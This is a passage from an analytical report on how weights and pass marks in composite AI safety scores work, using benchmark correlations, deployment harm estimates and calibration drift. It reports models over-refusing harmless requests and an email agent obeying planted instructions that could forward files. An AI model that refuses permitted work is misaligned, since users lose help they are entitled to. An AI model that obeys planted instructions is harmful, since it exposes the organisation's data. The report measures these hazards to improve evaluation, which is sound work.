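Two of the tests, BBH (reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from 14 subjects), had a correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average puts a third of its weight on what is nearly a single measurement. Dropping MMLU-Pro changed ED by less than 0.02, which confirms that it added almost no separate information. But dropping it also reduced the weight on the duplicated ability, which moved the leading model down to fourth and shifted 1,477 models by more than 100 places.

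Sha and Zhao then drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests. A different model took first place in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. The 38% depends heavily on how the weights are drawn. The leader changed in 12% of draws when the weights stayed close to equal, and in 63% when most of the weight often fell on one or two tests. The 12% is probably the better guide for a designer considering moderate changes. First place is also less stable than the ranking as a whole, since the order without MMLU-Pro still agreed closely with the original (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.946).

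Sha and Zhao also studied how benchmarks age. A set of tests may lose breadth because models bunch near the top of the tests, or because the tests have started to rank models in the same way. To separate these explanations, they sorted the leaderboard from weakest to strongest and calculated ED for overlapping groups of 500 models. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The decline remained after they gave every test the same variance within each group, so it came from stronger models' scores becoming more alike in pattern, not from bunching near the top.

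That comparison was by strength. To measure change over time, they used 134 coding agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. As the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%, ED fell by 28%. But the trend disappeared on the 70 tasks, out of 500, whose variance had hardly changed, so much of the apparent ageing was a ceiling effect. Both kinds of ageing change the effective weights in a composite, but they need different repairs. Harder questions can restore a metric's spread, but they won't help much if two tests rank systems alike. In that case, the score needs a test of something else.

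### Safety tests that pull in opposite directions

Some safety benchmarks duplicate each other, as on a capability leaderboard, but others are strongly negatively correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured both effects in their study, which found that refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm separate the models. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that would reproduce the correlations between tests, on the 134 models with valid scores on every test. A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a standard measure of misfit) of 0.32, where values below 0.06 count as a close fit. Two traits explained 69% and three explained 77%. Even three did not fit closely, and one criterion in a separate check on individual questions favoured two, so the evidence against a single "safety" trait is stronger than the evidence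 for exactly three.

Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so a plain average counts that behaviour several times. Scores on two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard tests for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests, and models score higher on it when they answer. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

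These figures give the effective weights in an equal-weight average of the three standardised tests. The variance of the sum is 3 + 2(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.90, and OR-Bench-Hard contributes 1 − 0.67 − 0.77 = −0.44 of it. Its effective weight is therefore −23%, although its nominal weight is 33%. The other two tests share the remaining 123%. A designer who adds an over-refusal test to stop models from winning by refusing everything would get a ranking in which models that do better on that test tend to come lower. The test would need a nominal weight above about 42% to reverse this.

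A model that stops refusing harmless requests, and changes in no other way, still gains points at the full nominal rate. The negative figure describes how existing models differ, and most of those that over-refuse less are also less strict with harmful requests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that a higher score means a stricter model on all three tests, raises the mean correlation between the tests from −0.18 to 0.78. A ranking of the models based on 25 well-chosen questions then has a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79. The resulting average measures strictness more cleanly, but it rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so few people would want to use it as a safety score.

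No choice of positive weights removes the conflict. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ, a weighted average of them cannot have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For HarmBench and SORRY-Bench the limit is 0.97, so one number can represent both very well. If the correlation is −0.7, the limit is 0.39. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting such abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total that combines them.

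### What effective weights leave undecided

A good defence of fixed weights is that an effective weight describes a particular population of systems, not what ought to matter. In the saturation example, refusing harmful requests was still important even though refusal ended with an effective weight of 2%. If the other systems refuse 98% of these requests and a new one refuses only half, its total falls by 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24 relative to theirs, about three and a half times the standard deviation of the totals. The nominal weight therefore still has a large effect when a system performs badly. Paruolo and colleagues accept the general point. They compare indices with the importance that their own designers declared, and say that statistics cannot judge between the values behind the indices.

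A shift in influence can be desirable. A buyer choosing among systems that all refuse 98% of harmful requests should choose largely on the metrics where the systems still differ. This argument fails if those differences are noise. Suppose the test of planted instructions has 100 independent items and every system has a 50% chance of resisting each one. Chance alone would give the measured scores a standard deviation of 0.05. At a weight of 0.2, this noise would contribute as much variance to the composite score as the saturated refusal metric does at a weight of 0.5.

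A metric's effective weight also depends on which systems the evaluator includes. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between a mathematics test and a reasoning test in a selected group of 188 models, but about +0.5 across all 4,576. A vendor could change a metric's effective weight by adding a few weak systems to the comparison. Automatically resetting nominal weights to match a target influence would therefore be unwise. It would be safer to publish effective weights beside the nominal ones and name the group of systems used to calculate them.

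Whether a mismatch is an error depends on what the designer meant by the weights. If they were meant to set how much of one metric should offset a loss in another, a weighted average works as intended, even when a metric with half the weight decides 2% of the ranking. If they were meant to show importance, the designer needs another method. Saltelli and colleagues describe one that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares systems in pairs, and the system that does better on a metric gets that metric's whole weight, so the spread of the scores no longer matters. In the first example, System A would get 0.8 of the weight and System B 0.2. A wins by a wide margin because the method ignores the size of each lead, including B's 45-point lead in resisting planted instructions.

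## Do different deployments need different weights, and how often does that change the verdict?

Two deployments need different weights if hazards occur at different rates in them, or if the same failure does more damage in one than in the other. New weights can reverse the verdict when one system refuses more harmful requests and the other resists attacks better, but a system that does worse on every metric will rank lower whatever the weights.

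### Weights from expected harm

Suppose a deployment meets hazard i on nᵢ occasions a month, and each failure does damage cᵢ. If a system handles a share xᵢ of these occasions well, its expected harm is

H = Σ nᵢcᵢ(1 − xᵢ)

A system that failed every time would do harm of Σ nᵢcᵢ. Each hazard's share of that maximum is the natural weight for its metric:

wᵢ = nᵢcᵢ / Σ nⱼcⱼ

Each hazard's weight is proportional to how often the hazard arises times the damage per failure. With these weights, the composite score is the share of the maximum expected harm that the system avoids, so the highest-scoring system has the least expected harm.

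The table applies this to a public chat assistant and an agent that reads a company's email. The monthly figures are hypothetical, and damage is in arbitrary units, with each needless refusal counted as 10.

| Hazard | Chat assistant: cases × damage | Weight | Email agent: cases × damage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 500 × 100 = 50,000 | 0.5 | 300 × 100 = 30,000 | 0.3 |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | 3,000 × 10 = 30,000 | 0.3 | 2,000 × 10 = 20,000 | 0.2 |
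| Planted instruction | 100 × 200 = 20,000 | 0.2 | 200 × 250 = 50,000 | 0.5 |

The email agent serves employees, who make fewer harmful requests than the public. But it reads messages from strangers, so it encounters twice as many planted instructions. Each one it follows does more damage because the agent can forward files.

The chat assistant's weights are those of the earlier example. The email agent's weights reverse both verdicts at the pass mark of 0.80.

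| | Chat assistant | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.825, pass | 0.665, fail |
| System B | 0.795, fail | 0.815, pass |
| Expected harm from A | 17,500 | 33,500 |
| Expected harm from B | 20,500 | 18,500 |

For the email agent, A's score is 0.285 + 0.180 + 0.200 = 0.665 and B's is 0.240 + 0.150 + 0.425 = 0.815. A company that used the chat assistant's weights for both deployments would choose A to read its email and suffer 81% more harm than with B.

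The two systems tie when planted instructions have a weight of 0.25, so the company can work out how accurate its estimates have to be. For the email agent, B remains the better choice unless the company has overestimated the harm from planted instructions by a factor of three or more. For the chat assistant, the table puts that harm at 20,000 units and the tie comes at 26,667, so A is the wrong choice if the estimate is more than a quarter too low. Damage estimates are rarely accurate to within a quarter, so the chat assistant's ranking deserves much less confidence than the email agent's.

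The email agent's owner can avoid most of the estimating. The largest of three weights is always at least one third, which is more than 0.25. Anyone who agrees that planted instructions are the most important of the three hazards should therefore prefer B, whatever weights they would choose.

The formula assumes that hazards arrive at the same rate whichever system the company installs. But attackers who learn that an agent obeys planted instructions will probably send more of them, so A's true harm in the email deployment could be well above 33,500. The formula also treats 20 needless refusals by the chat assistant as equal to one planted instruction obeyed, which not everyone would accept.

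### The same trade-off in published results

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, June 2025) tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and 500 harmless prompts on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis later adapted the test for its Safety Index. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the response to each adversarial prompt. Each set of prompts produces a score from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

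| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Developers have long since replaced these models, but the results show the trade-off unusually clearly. If risk has weight w and over-refusal has 1 − w, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tie when

52.20w = 20.40(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.28. Claude does better above that weight and Gemini below it.

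Whether a weight of 0.28 is too low for risk depends on how often a deployment receives adversarial prompts. At that weight, where the models tie, the expected harm from adversarial prompts is 0.39 times that from harmless ones. For a service that receives a thousand harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every adversarial one, Claude is the better choice only if a harmful answer does more than 391 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Few people would doubt that help with a bomb does that much damage, but it is less obvious for some of the fraud prompts. These ratios are rough because the risk score comes from answers to the experts' questions and is not a simple failure rate.

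Among the four models, o1 comes first at any weight on risk between 0.08 and 0.69. Claude comes first above that range and DeepSeek-R1 below it. Gemini doesn't come first at any weight, even though no other model beats it on both scores and a buyer who wanted risk below 70 and over-refusal below 2 would choose it.

### Where deployment weights come from

A company with a system already in use can count hazards in its logs. Before launch it has to estimate them, and one way is simulation. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HEV Generative Sandbox*, break down the frequency of harmful responses into three factors:

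LEF = E[CF(s) × PoA(p, r | s) × Vuln(h | s, p, r)]

LEF is the loss event frequency, and E is the average over situations in a domain. CF is how often situation s arises. PoA is the chance that a user then writes prompt p and gets response r. Vuln is 1 if the response causes harm of type h and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tested seven models on about 1,000 questions in each of six domains, with four types of simulated user. For ordinary users, the average rate of harmful responses was 28.2% in law and 9.0% on encyclopedic questions. The ranking of the models also changed between domains, so a law firm and a clinic could not rely on the same one. Vicuna-7B had the lowest rate of the seven in law (20.7%) and the highest in medicine (19.0%).

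The mix of users can matter as much as the subject. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 14.3% of ordinary users' prompts and 60.1% of adversarial ones, compared with 17.2% and 41.5% for GLM-4. GPT-4 is therefore safer for a service with few attackers, but GLM-4 becomes safer once about 13% of prompts are adversarial. Liu and colleagues used another language model to write the questions and the attacks, so real traffic could be quite different. They also count every harmful response equally, so their method can help an organisation estimate how often failures happen, but the organisation must still estimate how much damage they do.

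*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, recommends testing the whole application. A system prompt, a document search or a filter can change how safely a model behaves, so results for the model alone may not hold for the application. The paper also advises each organisation to draw up its own list of risks. A maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers, while the provider of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities.

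Their method sets weights implicitly, through the number of test prompts for each risk. The safety score is the share of prompts that get a safe response, and the researchers allow more prompts for risks that are more common or more severe. If 400 of 1,600 prompts concern medical advice, medical advice has a weight of 0.25. For a chatbot that teaches biology, they would leave those prompts out, which would make the weight zero. An organisation that copies someone else's set of prompts also copies these weights, possibly without noticing.

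The choice of weights can change scores a lot because models do much better on some risks than on others. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports average safety scores of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Moving a tenth of the total weight from misinformation to privacy would lower the average model's score by about seven points. The exact gap is uncertain because Contreras used only 25 prompts per risk and his company sells the testing tool. But a score for a deployment that handles personal data has to include privacy, which the Artificial Analysis index omits.

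When an organisation has no counts or simulations, it can ask experts or use past scores and decisions. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, scores language models on seven aspects of banking work and lists five ways to obtain weights:

- Analytic hierarchy process: experts compare every pair of metrics for importance. Seven metrics take 21 comparisons per expert.
- Best-worst method: experts name the most and least important metrics and compare the others with those two, which takes about half the effort.
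- Principal component analysis: a program takes the weights from the direction in which the scores vary most.
- Entropy weighting: a program takes each weight from the entropy of that metric's scores, a statistical measure of how varied they are.
- Revealed-preference regression: the organisation records which outputs its reviewers accept and finds the weights that best predict their decisions.

Principal component analysis and entropy weighting measure how scores vary, not how much a failure matters, although both methods look objective. So either could give a saturated metric a very small weight. Regression on reviewers' decisions comes closest to expected harm, if reviewers notice the harm. Ahuja considers it the most rigorous of the five methods, but it needs records that a new deployment won't have.

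Ahuja also publishes default weights for different kinds of work, which he based on practitioners' knowledge. Numerical consistency has a weight of 0.25 when a model extracts figures from a prospectus and 0.05 when it searches for precedents, while the weight on traceable evidence rises from 0.15 for the first task to 0.30 for the second. *EmbodiedGovBench* lets domain experts define weight profiles, such as one for safety-critical robots that puts more weight on authorised actions and safe recovery. Its 22 weights are equal by default within each group, and *EmbodiedGovBench* acknowledges that none has been calibrated against data.

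Software security has a long-established way to adjust a shared score for local conditions. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score describes the flaw itself. An organisation can then make an environmental adjustment for how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability on the affected machine. In version 3.1, a high need multiplies the matching impact by 1.5, and a low need halves it.

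Some flaws let anyone on the internet read all of a server's data without logging in, but alter nothing. Such a flaw has a base score of 7.5 (high). Its adjusted score is 9.3 (critical) on a server with patients' records and 5.7 (medium) on one that holds only public documents. Everyone can compare the base score, and each organisation can act on its adjusted score. An AI safety score could work the same way, with standard weights for the published ranking and local weights for the decision to deploy.

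In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The rating covers the capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. Like a CVSS base score, it doesn't account for the setting in which the system is used, so an organisation would still need to work out the likely damage in its own deployment.

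### How often other weights change the winner

Researchers usually measure the effect of weights by drawing many sets at random and ranking the systems under each. They often draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces weights that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how close the draws stay to equal weights. At α = 1 every possible set is equally likely, and at α = 20 the weights are nearly equal.

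The flip rate is the share of draws whose winner differs from the most frequent winner. For Systems A and B, we can calculate it exactly. B wins when planted instructions get a weight above 0.25, and at α = 1 the chance of that is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.56. A wins the other 44% of draws, so the flip rate is 44%.

Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

C is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and n is the number of systems. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones. With seven systems there are 21 pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems in one of two identical rankings lowers tau from 1 to 0.905.

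In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Chakshu Baweja applied both measures to seven simulated designs for positioning and timing equipment. Each design had sub-scores in seven categories, such as verifying signals and recovering from an attack. Baweja ranked the designs under 2,000 random sets of weights in each of five scenarios: normal conditions, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), meaconing (rebroadcasting genuine signals) and a combined attack.

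| Draws | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, α = 1 | 22.0% |
| Each type of attack, α = 1 | about 1% |
| All five scenarios together, α = 1 | 5.3% |
| All five scenarios together, nearly equal weights | 0.4% |

Under attack, the design with several independent sources of position and time won under almost any weights. In normal conditions it had a serious rival, a simple receiver that got credit for every protective technique its maker declared. The average tau was 0.90 at α = 1, so most of each ranking stayed the same. The pooled figure of 5.3% averages one contested case with four easy ones, so it is a poor guide to any one scenario. For a buyer choosing equipment for normal conditions, the relevant figure is 22%. Sha and Zhao's figure for a leaderboard of language models was higher still, at 38%.

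Baweja set a 95% threshold for calling a winner stable and tested it with nearly equal weights, which he considers the defensible ones. The winner easily exceeded the threshold. But draws near equal weights test only small departures from equality, and a deployment may have good reasons for a large one. Systems A and B score 0.75 and 0.80 under equal weights, so B would win nearly every draw at a high enough α, yet the chat assistant's weights still favour A. So a low flip rate near equal weights doesn't settle the choice for a deployment whose hazards are very unequal.

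The choice of scenario can affect a rating even when no weights are used. Baweja also gave each design a maturity level from 0 to 4, set mainly by its lowest sub-score. The design with several independent sources reached Level 3 under jamming, spoofing and the combined attack, Level 2 under meaconing and Level 0 in normal conditions. The other six stayed at Level 0 throughout. The Level 0 in normal conditions is partly an artefact, since a design can't demonstrate recovery when nothing has gone wrong. The difference between Level 2 under meaconing and Level 3 under the other attacks is better evidence that ratings should be reported with the threat they apply to. These results come from a simulation of designs that Baweja chose to expose particular weaknesses, so the percentages don't carry over to real equipment or to AI systems.

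*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on how they govern AI. It weights government policy at 0.6, enabling conditions such as the rule of law at 0.3, and civil society engagement at 0.1. An audit recalculated the ranking with 47 models that varied the scaling, the weights and the averaging method. Among the linear models, 65.2% of countries moved by ten places or fewer, so about a third moved further.

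Ranks at the top and bottom varied less than those in the middle. Norway came first in every model behind the published ranges. South Africa ranked 77th, with a range of 48th to 79th, and China ranked 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd. These ranges are narrower than the full test would give, because the researchers drop each country's highest and lowest rank and leave out geometric averages, which penalise uneven results and changed the ranking most.

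Equal weights changed the ranking more than random ones did, because the audit drew its random weights from a range closer to the official set. So a designer can make a score look stable by testing only weights close to those already chosen. The official weights also reflect data quality. Adeleke and colleagues expect to raise the weight on civil society engagement when they have better data on it, so a low weight in this index doesn't necessarily mean low importance.

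### Rankings that no weights can change

The difference between two systems' scores is

S_A − S_B = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

If A does at least as well as B on every metric, no term in this sum is negative, and A scores at least as high under any weights. Decision theorists call this dominance. It becomes rarer as the number of metrics grows. If the metrics were independent, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other would be 50% with two metrics, 25% with three and less than 2% with seven. Positive correlation between metrics makes dominance more common.

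*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) had seven models run a simulated online clothes shop. Its score weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity, which means taking part in every period of the task, at 0.1. Dominance explains why the ranking barely changed when the researchers recalculated the score with more weight on reliability.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
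|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol changed places. Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, and in 20 of the 21 pairs one model led on both other metrics, so no weights could have reversed those pairs. In the remaining pair, Gemini scored higher on business and GPT scored higher on reliability.

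The weights hardly affect the ranking of the models, but they can change whether human experts outscore every model. Human experts averaged 0.708, just ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because they scored higher on reliability (0.944), although slightly lower on business (0.599). With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, DeepSeek would lead by 0.676 to 0.674.

Raghuvanshi and colleagues did not recalculate how many runs passed, because they had set the pass marks for the original weights. The heavier weight on reliability raises every model's average by 0.05 to 0.08. If an evaluator changed the weights but kept the old pass marks, more runs would probably pass even though no model behaved differently.

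In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), another stable case, the choice of weights mattered less than the choice of data. Four models took part in psychology experiments through a web browser. The composite score gives a weight of 0.15 to finishing the experiment, 0.35 to accuracy and 0.50 to showing patterns typical of people. The models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights, including one that ignored completion and accuracy.

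That held when the researchers counted every session. But many sessions ended too early to measure much, and only 41 of Qwen3-VL-235B's 100 sessions were measurable. When they counted only measurable sessions, the model's score rose from 26.4 to 48.3 and it moved from last place to third, with the weights unchanged. When they also ignored completion and accuracy, it moved to second. For a model that often fails to finish, the choice of which sessions to count matters more than any of the reweightings they tried.

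Dominance also depends on which model judges the outputs. When Ahuja had four models extract bond terms from prospectuses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored at least as high as each of the other three on all seven metrics, so no weights could move it from first place. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge in that comparison. Ahuja had three other models judge the same outputs. Across all tasks, all four judges put Llama 3.3 70B last but disagreed about which model came first.

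In Adeleke and colleagues' index, changing the pillar weights can't reverse the order of two countries if one leads on all three pillars. But scaling the indicators inside a pillar differently could change the pillar scores, and the lead might then disappear. Adeleke and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they write that method choices cannot reverse the order.

### Letting each party choose its own weights

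If different deployments may have different weights, a vendor can argue for whichever weights suit its product. Calculating the weights from expected harm makes this harder but does not prevent it. For the chat assistant, B's vendor could argue that obeying a planted instruction does 270 units of damage instead of 200. That would raise the weight on planted instructions to just over 0.25 and put B ahead. The damage from each planted instruction is much easier to dispute than the number of them, which can be checked against logs.

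The extreme version of free choice is an established method called benefit-of-the-doubt weighting, which economists developed for comparing countries' performance. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) use it in *The Token Efficiency Index* to compare how economically organisations use AI models. A computer program finds the weights that are most favourable to each organisation:

CIₒ = max Σ wᵢxᵢₒ, where all wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every organisation j

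Here xᵢₒ is the score of organisation o on metric i. The second condition means that no organisation may score above 1 with the weights chosen for o. The weights don't have to add up to 1.

The method is useful for finding weak performers. If System C scores exactly 80% of what System A scores on every metric, no weights can raise C's score above 0.80, so its vendor can't blame the weights for the low result.

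It is much worse at approving systems. Seven of the 39 organisations in the study got a perfect score, several by putting nearly all the weight on one metric. Systems A and B would also get 1.0, A by counting only refusal and B by counting only resistance to planted instructions. Wong and colleagues reduce the influence of outliers by comparing each organisation with random groups of its peers, but each organisation still gets its own favourable weights.

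Limiting the weights may not stop vendors from choosing ones that let their systems pass. Suppose each of the three metrics must have a weight of at least 0.2 and the weights must add up to 1. A's vendor could still reach 0.83 by giving refusal a weight of 0.6, and B's could reach 0.82 by giving planted instructions a weight of 0.6. Both systems would pass at 0.80 for both the chat assistant and the email agent.

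The weights should therefore be set for each deployment. The organisation that will bear the harm, or a regulator acting for the people who will, can publish its estimates of frequency and damage before seeing any results, and apply the same weights to every system that competes for the job. If the winner changes within the plausible range of those estimates, as it does for the chat assistant, the organisation should publish that range and choose between the systems on their separate metrics.

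## When does a fixed pass mark stop meaning the same thing?

A fixed pass mark stops meaning the same thing when the severity of a mistake, the frequency of harm, the number of requests or the measuring instrument changes. The pass mark itself stays the same in all four cases, so readers can't detect the change from the score alone.

A pass mark applies to a whole system, but organisations also use thresholds on single requests. For example, a filter blocks a request if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The effects of base rates and the severity of each kind of error are easiest to work out for a filter like this.

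### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has probability p of being harmful. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed harm (a false negative). Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Blocking is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and solving for p gives the cut-off

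t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.01, and the filter should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

For the email agent described earlier, a needless refusal is a loss of 10 units and obeying a planted instruction is a loss of 250, so the cut-off for planted instructions is 10/260, or 3.8%. For harmful requests, where a failure is a loss of 100, the cut-off is 10/110, or 9.1%. A single deployment therefore needs more than one cut-off. If the company then lets the agent make payments, and obeying a planted instruction becomes a loss of 5,000, the cut-off for planted instructions drops to 0.2%. A filter still set at 3.8% would let through many requests that it should now block.

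A human reviewer adds a third choice to allowing or blocking text. If a review counts as a loss of 2 units and the reviewer is always right, the email agent should send a suspected planted instruction for review when its probability of harm is between 0.8% (2/250) and 80% (1 − 2/10). Below 0.8%, the agent should let the text through, and above 80%, the filter should block it without review.

All these cut-offs depend on the probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the requests rated at 10% are harmful. A filter can rank requests well from safest to most dangerous and still be badly calibrated.

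### How often harm occurs

For a detector that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful requests are.

| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught per million | False alarms per million | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
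| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |

Blocking can be justified even when only 1.8% of alarms are correct. At that rate there are about 55 false alarms for each correct one, so blocking is worthwhile if missing a harm is more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm. That is plausible for help with a weapon but unlikely for a rude joke.

If a filter produces calibrated probabilities in a setting where a share π of requests is harmful, its operator can correct them for a new share π′:

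p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose the filter was calibrated on traffic where 10% of requests were harmful and then moved to a service where 0.1% are. A request it rates as 50% likely to be harmful now has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. To keep blocking only requests that are more likely harmful than not, the operator would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected rating from 0.5 to 0.991.

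Adjusting for the base rate works only if harmful requests look the same in both settings and so do harmless ones. A filter moved from a general chatbot to a hospital will receive many harmless questions about overdoses, so its false-alarm rate will probably rise, and the adjustment cannot correct for that.

### How many requests there are

A system that fails on 0.1% of requests fails 10 times in 10,000 requests and a million times in a billion. Its composite score is the same in both cases, even if the weights come from expected harm. The earlier chat assistant had a maximum possible harm of 100,000 units a month, so a pass mark of 0.80 allowed 20,000. If every kind of request becomes ten times as common, the weights stay the same and System A still scores 0.825, but its expected harm rises from 17,500 to 175,000 units a month. Keeping the limit at 20,000 would then require a pass mark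 of 0.98.

Whether the limit should stay at 20,000 is open to argument. Each user of the larger service faces the same risk as before, and the benefits have presumably grown with the number of users. Someone choosing an assistant for personal use can reasonably consider only the rate, but a regulator has more reason to consider the total, especially when failures harm people who never chose to use the service. Many failures in a large service can also happen at once, because an attack that works on one copy of a model usually works on all of them.

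A stricter pass mark also needs a bigger test. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Few safety tests are that large, so a test score can't establish that a very large service will cause little total harm.

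### Risk estimates that drift

Medicine has good evidence on how fixed thresholds perform over time because hospitals usually find out which patients fell ill or died, whereas the operator of a safety filter rarely learns what a user did with an answer.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes two long studies. In the first, Davis and colleagues (2017) built models of acute kidney injury from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The models' c-statistic stayed at about 0.75. The c-statistic is the chance that a model gives a patient who develops the condition a higher risk than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The condition became rarer, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions. By the base-rate formula, that fall alone would mean that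 patients given a 10% risk had a real risk of 8.1%. Patients' ages, illnesses and medicines changed too, so the lower base rate may explain only part of the overestimation.

The second study compared actual deaths with the predictions of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the rate EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. A surgeon who turned down patients above a fixed predicted risk would, by the end, have been refusing people whose real risk was much lower than that of patients with the same predicted risk ten years earlier.

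*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. The table gives each measure before deployment, in the first six months and afterwards. AUROC is another name for the c-statistic.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
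| Risk of sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory results | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme. A slope of 0.71 would by itself mean that patients rated at 90% had a real risk of 83%, and patients rated at 1% had a real risk of 3.7%. The second error is worse for anyone using a 1% cut-off.

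In the first six months, the deterioration model ranked patients almost as well as before, but its slope had already clearly fallen. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem. The scan model's ranking worsened the most of the four, although its slope held up best.

Changes in the base rate can't explain much of the deterioration model's drift, because the share of patients who needed intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Kopanitsa found that the loss of calibration was much more strongly associated with missing and late inputs, such as laboratory results that had not yet arrived, than with changes in patients' demographics. These are associations within one organisation, so they don't prove the cause. But a safety filter could plausibly drift the same way if a software update stopped sending it the earlier part of each conversation.

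Calibration can fail between places as well as over time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a new site. But its calibration slope there was 0.304, and only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted.

A threshold on a composite also depends on how its inputs are correlated. Sarkar, Kenney and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Composite Longitudinal Biomarker Scores for Improved Cancer Risk Assessment*, combine several blood markers into one score and give the cut-off that keeps false alarms at a chosen rate:

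c = z√(w′Σw)

Here w′Σw is the variance of the total for standardised markers in healthy people, and z is 2.33 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The same formula applies to a filter that averages two standardised warning signals. If the signals are uncorrelated on harmless requests, the cut-off is 1.65. If their correlation later rises to 0.5 and the operator keeps the cut-off at 1.65, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 2.9%. With a million harmless requests a day, that adds 19,000 false alarms a day, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

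### When the judge changes

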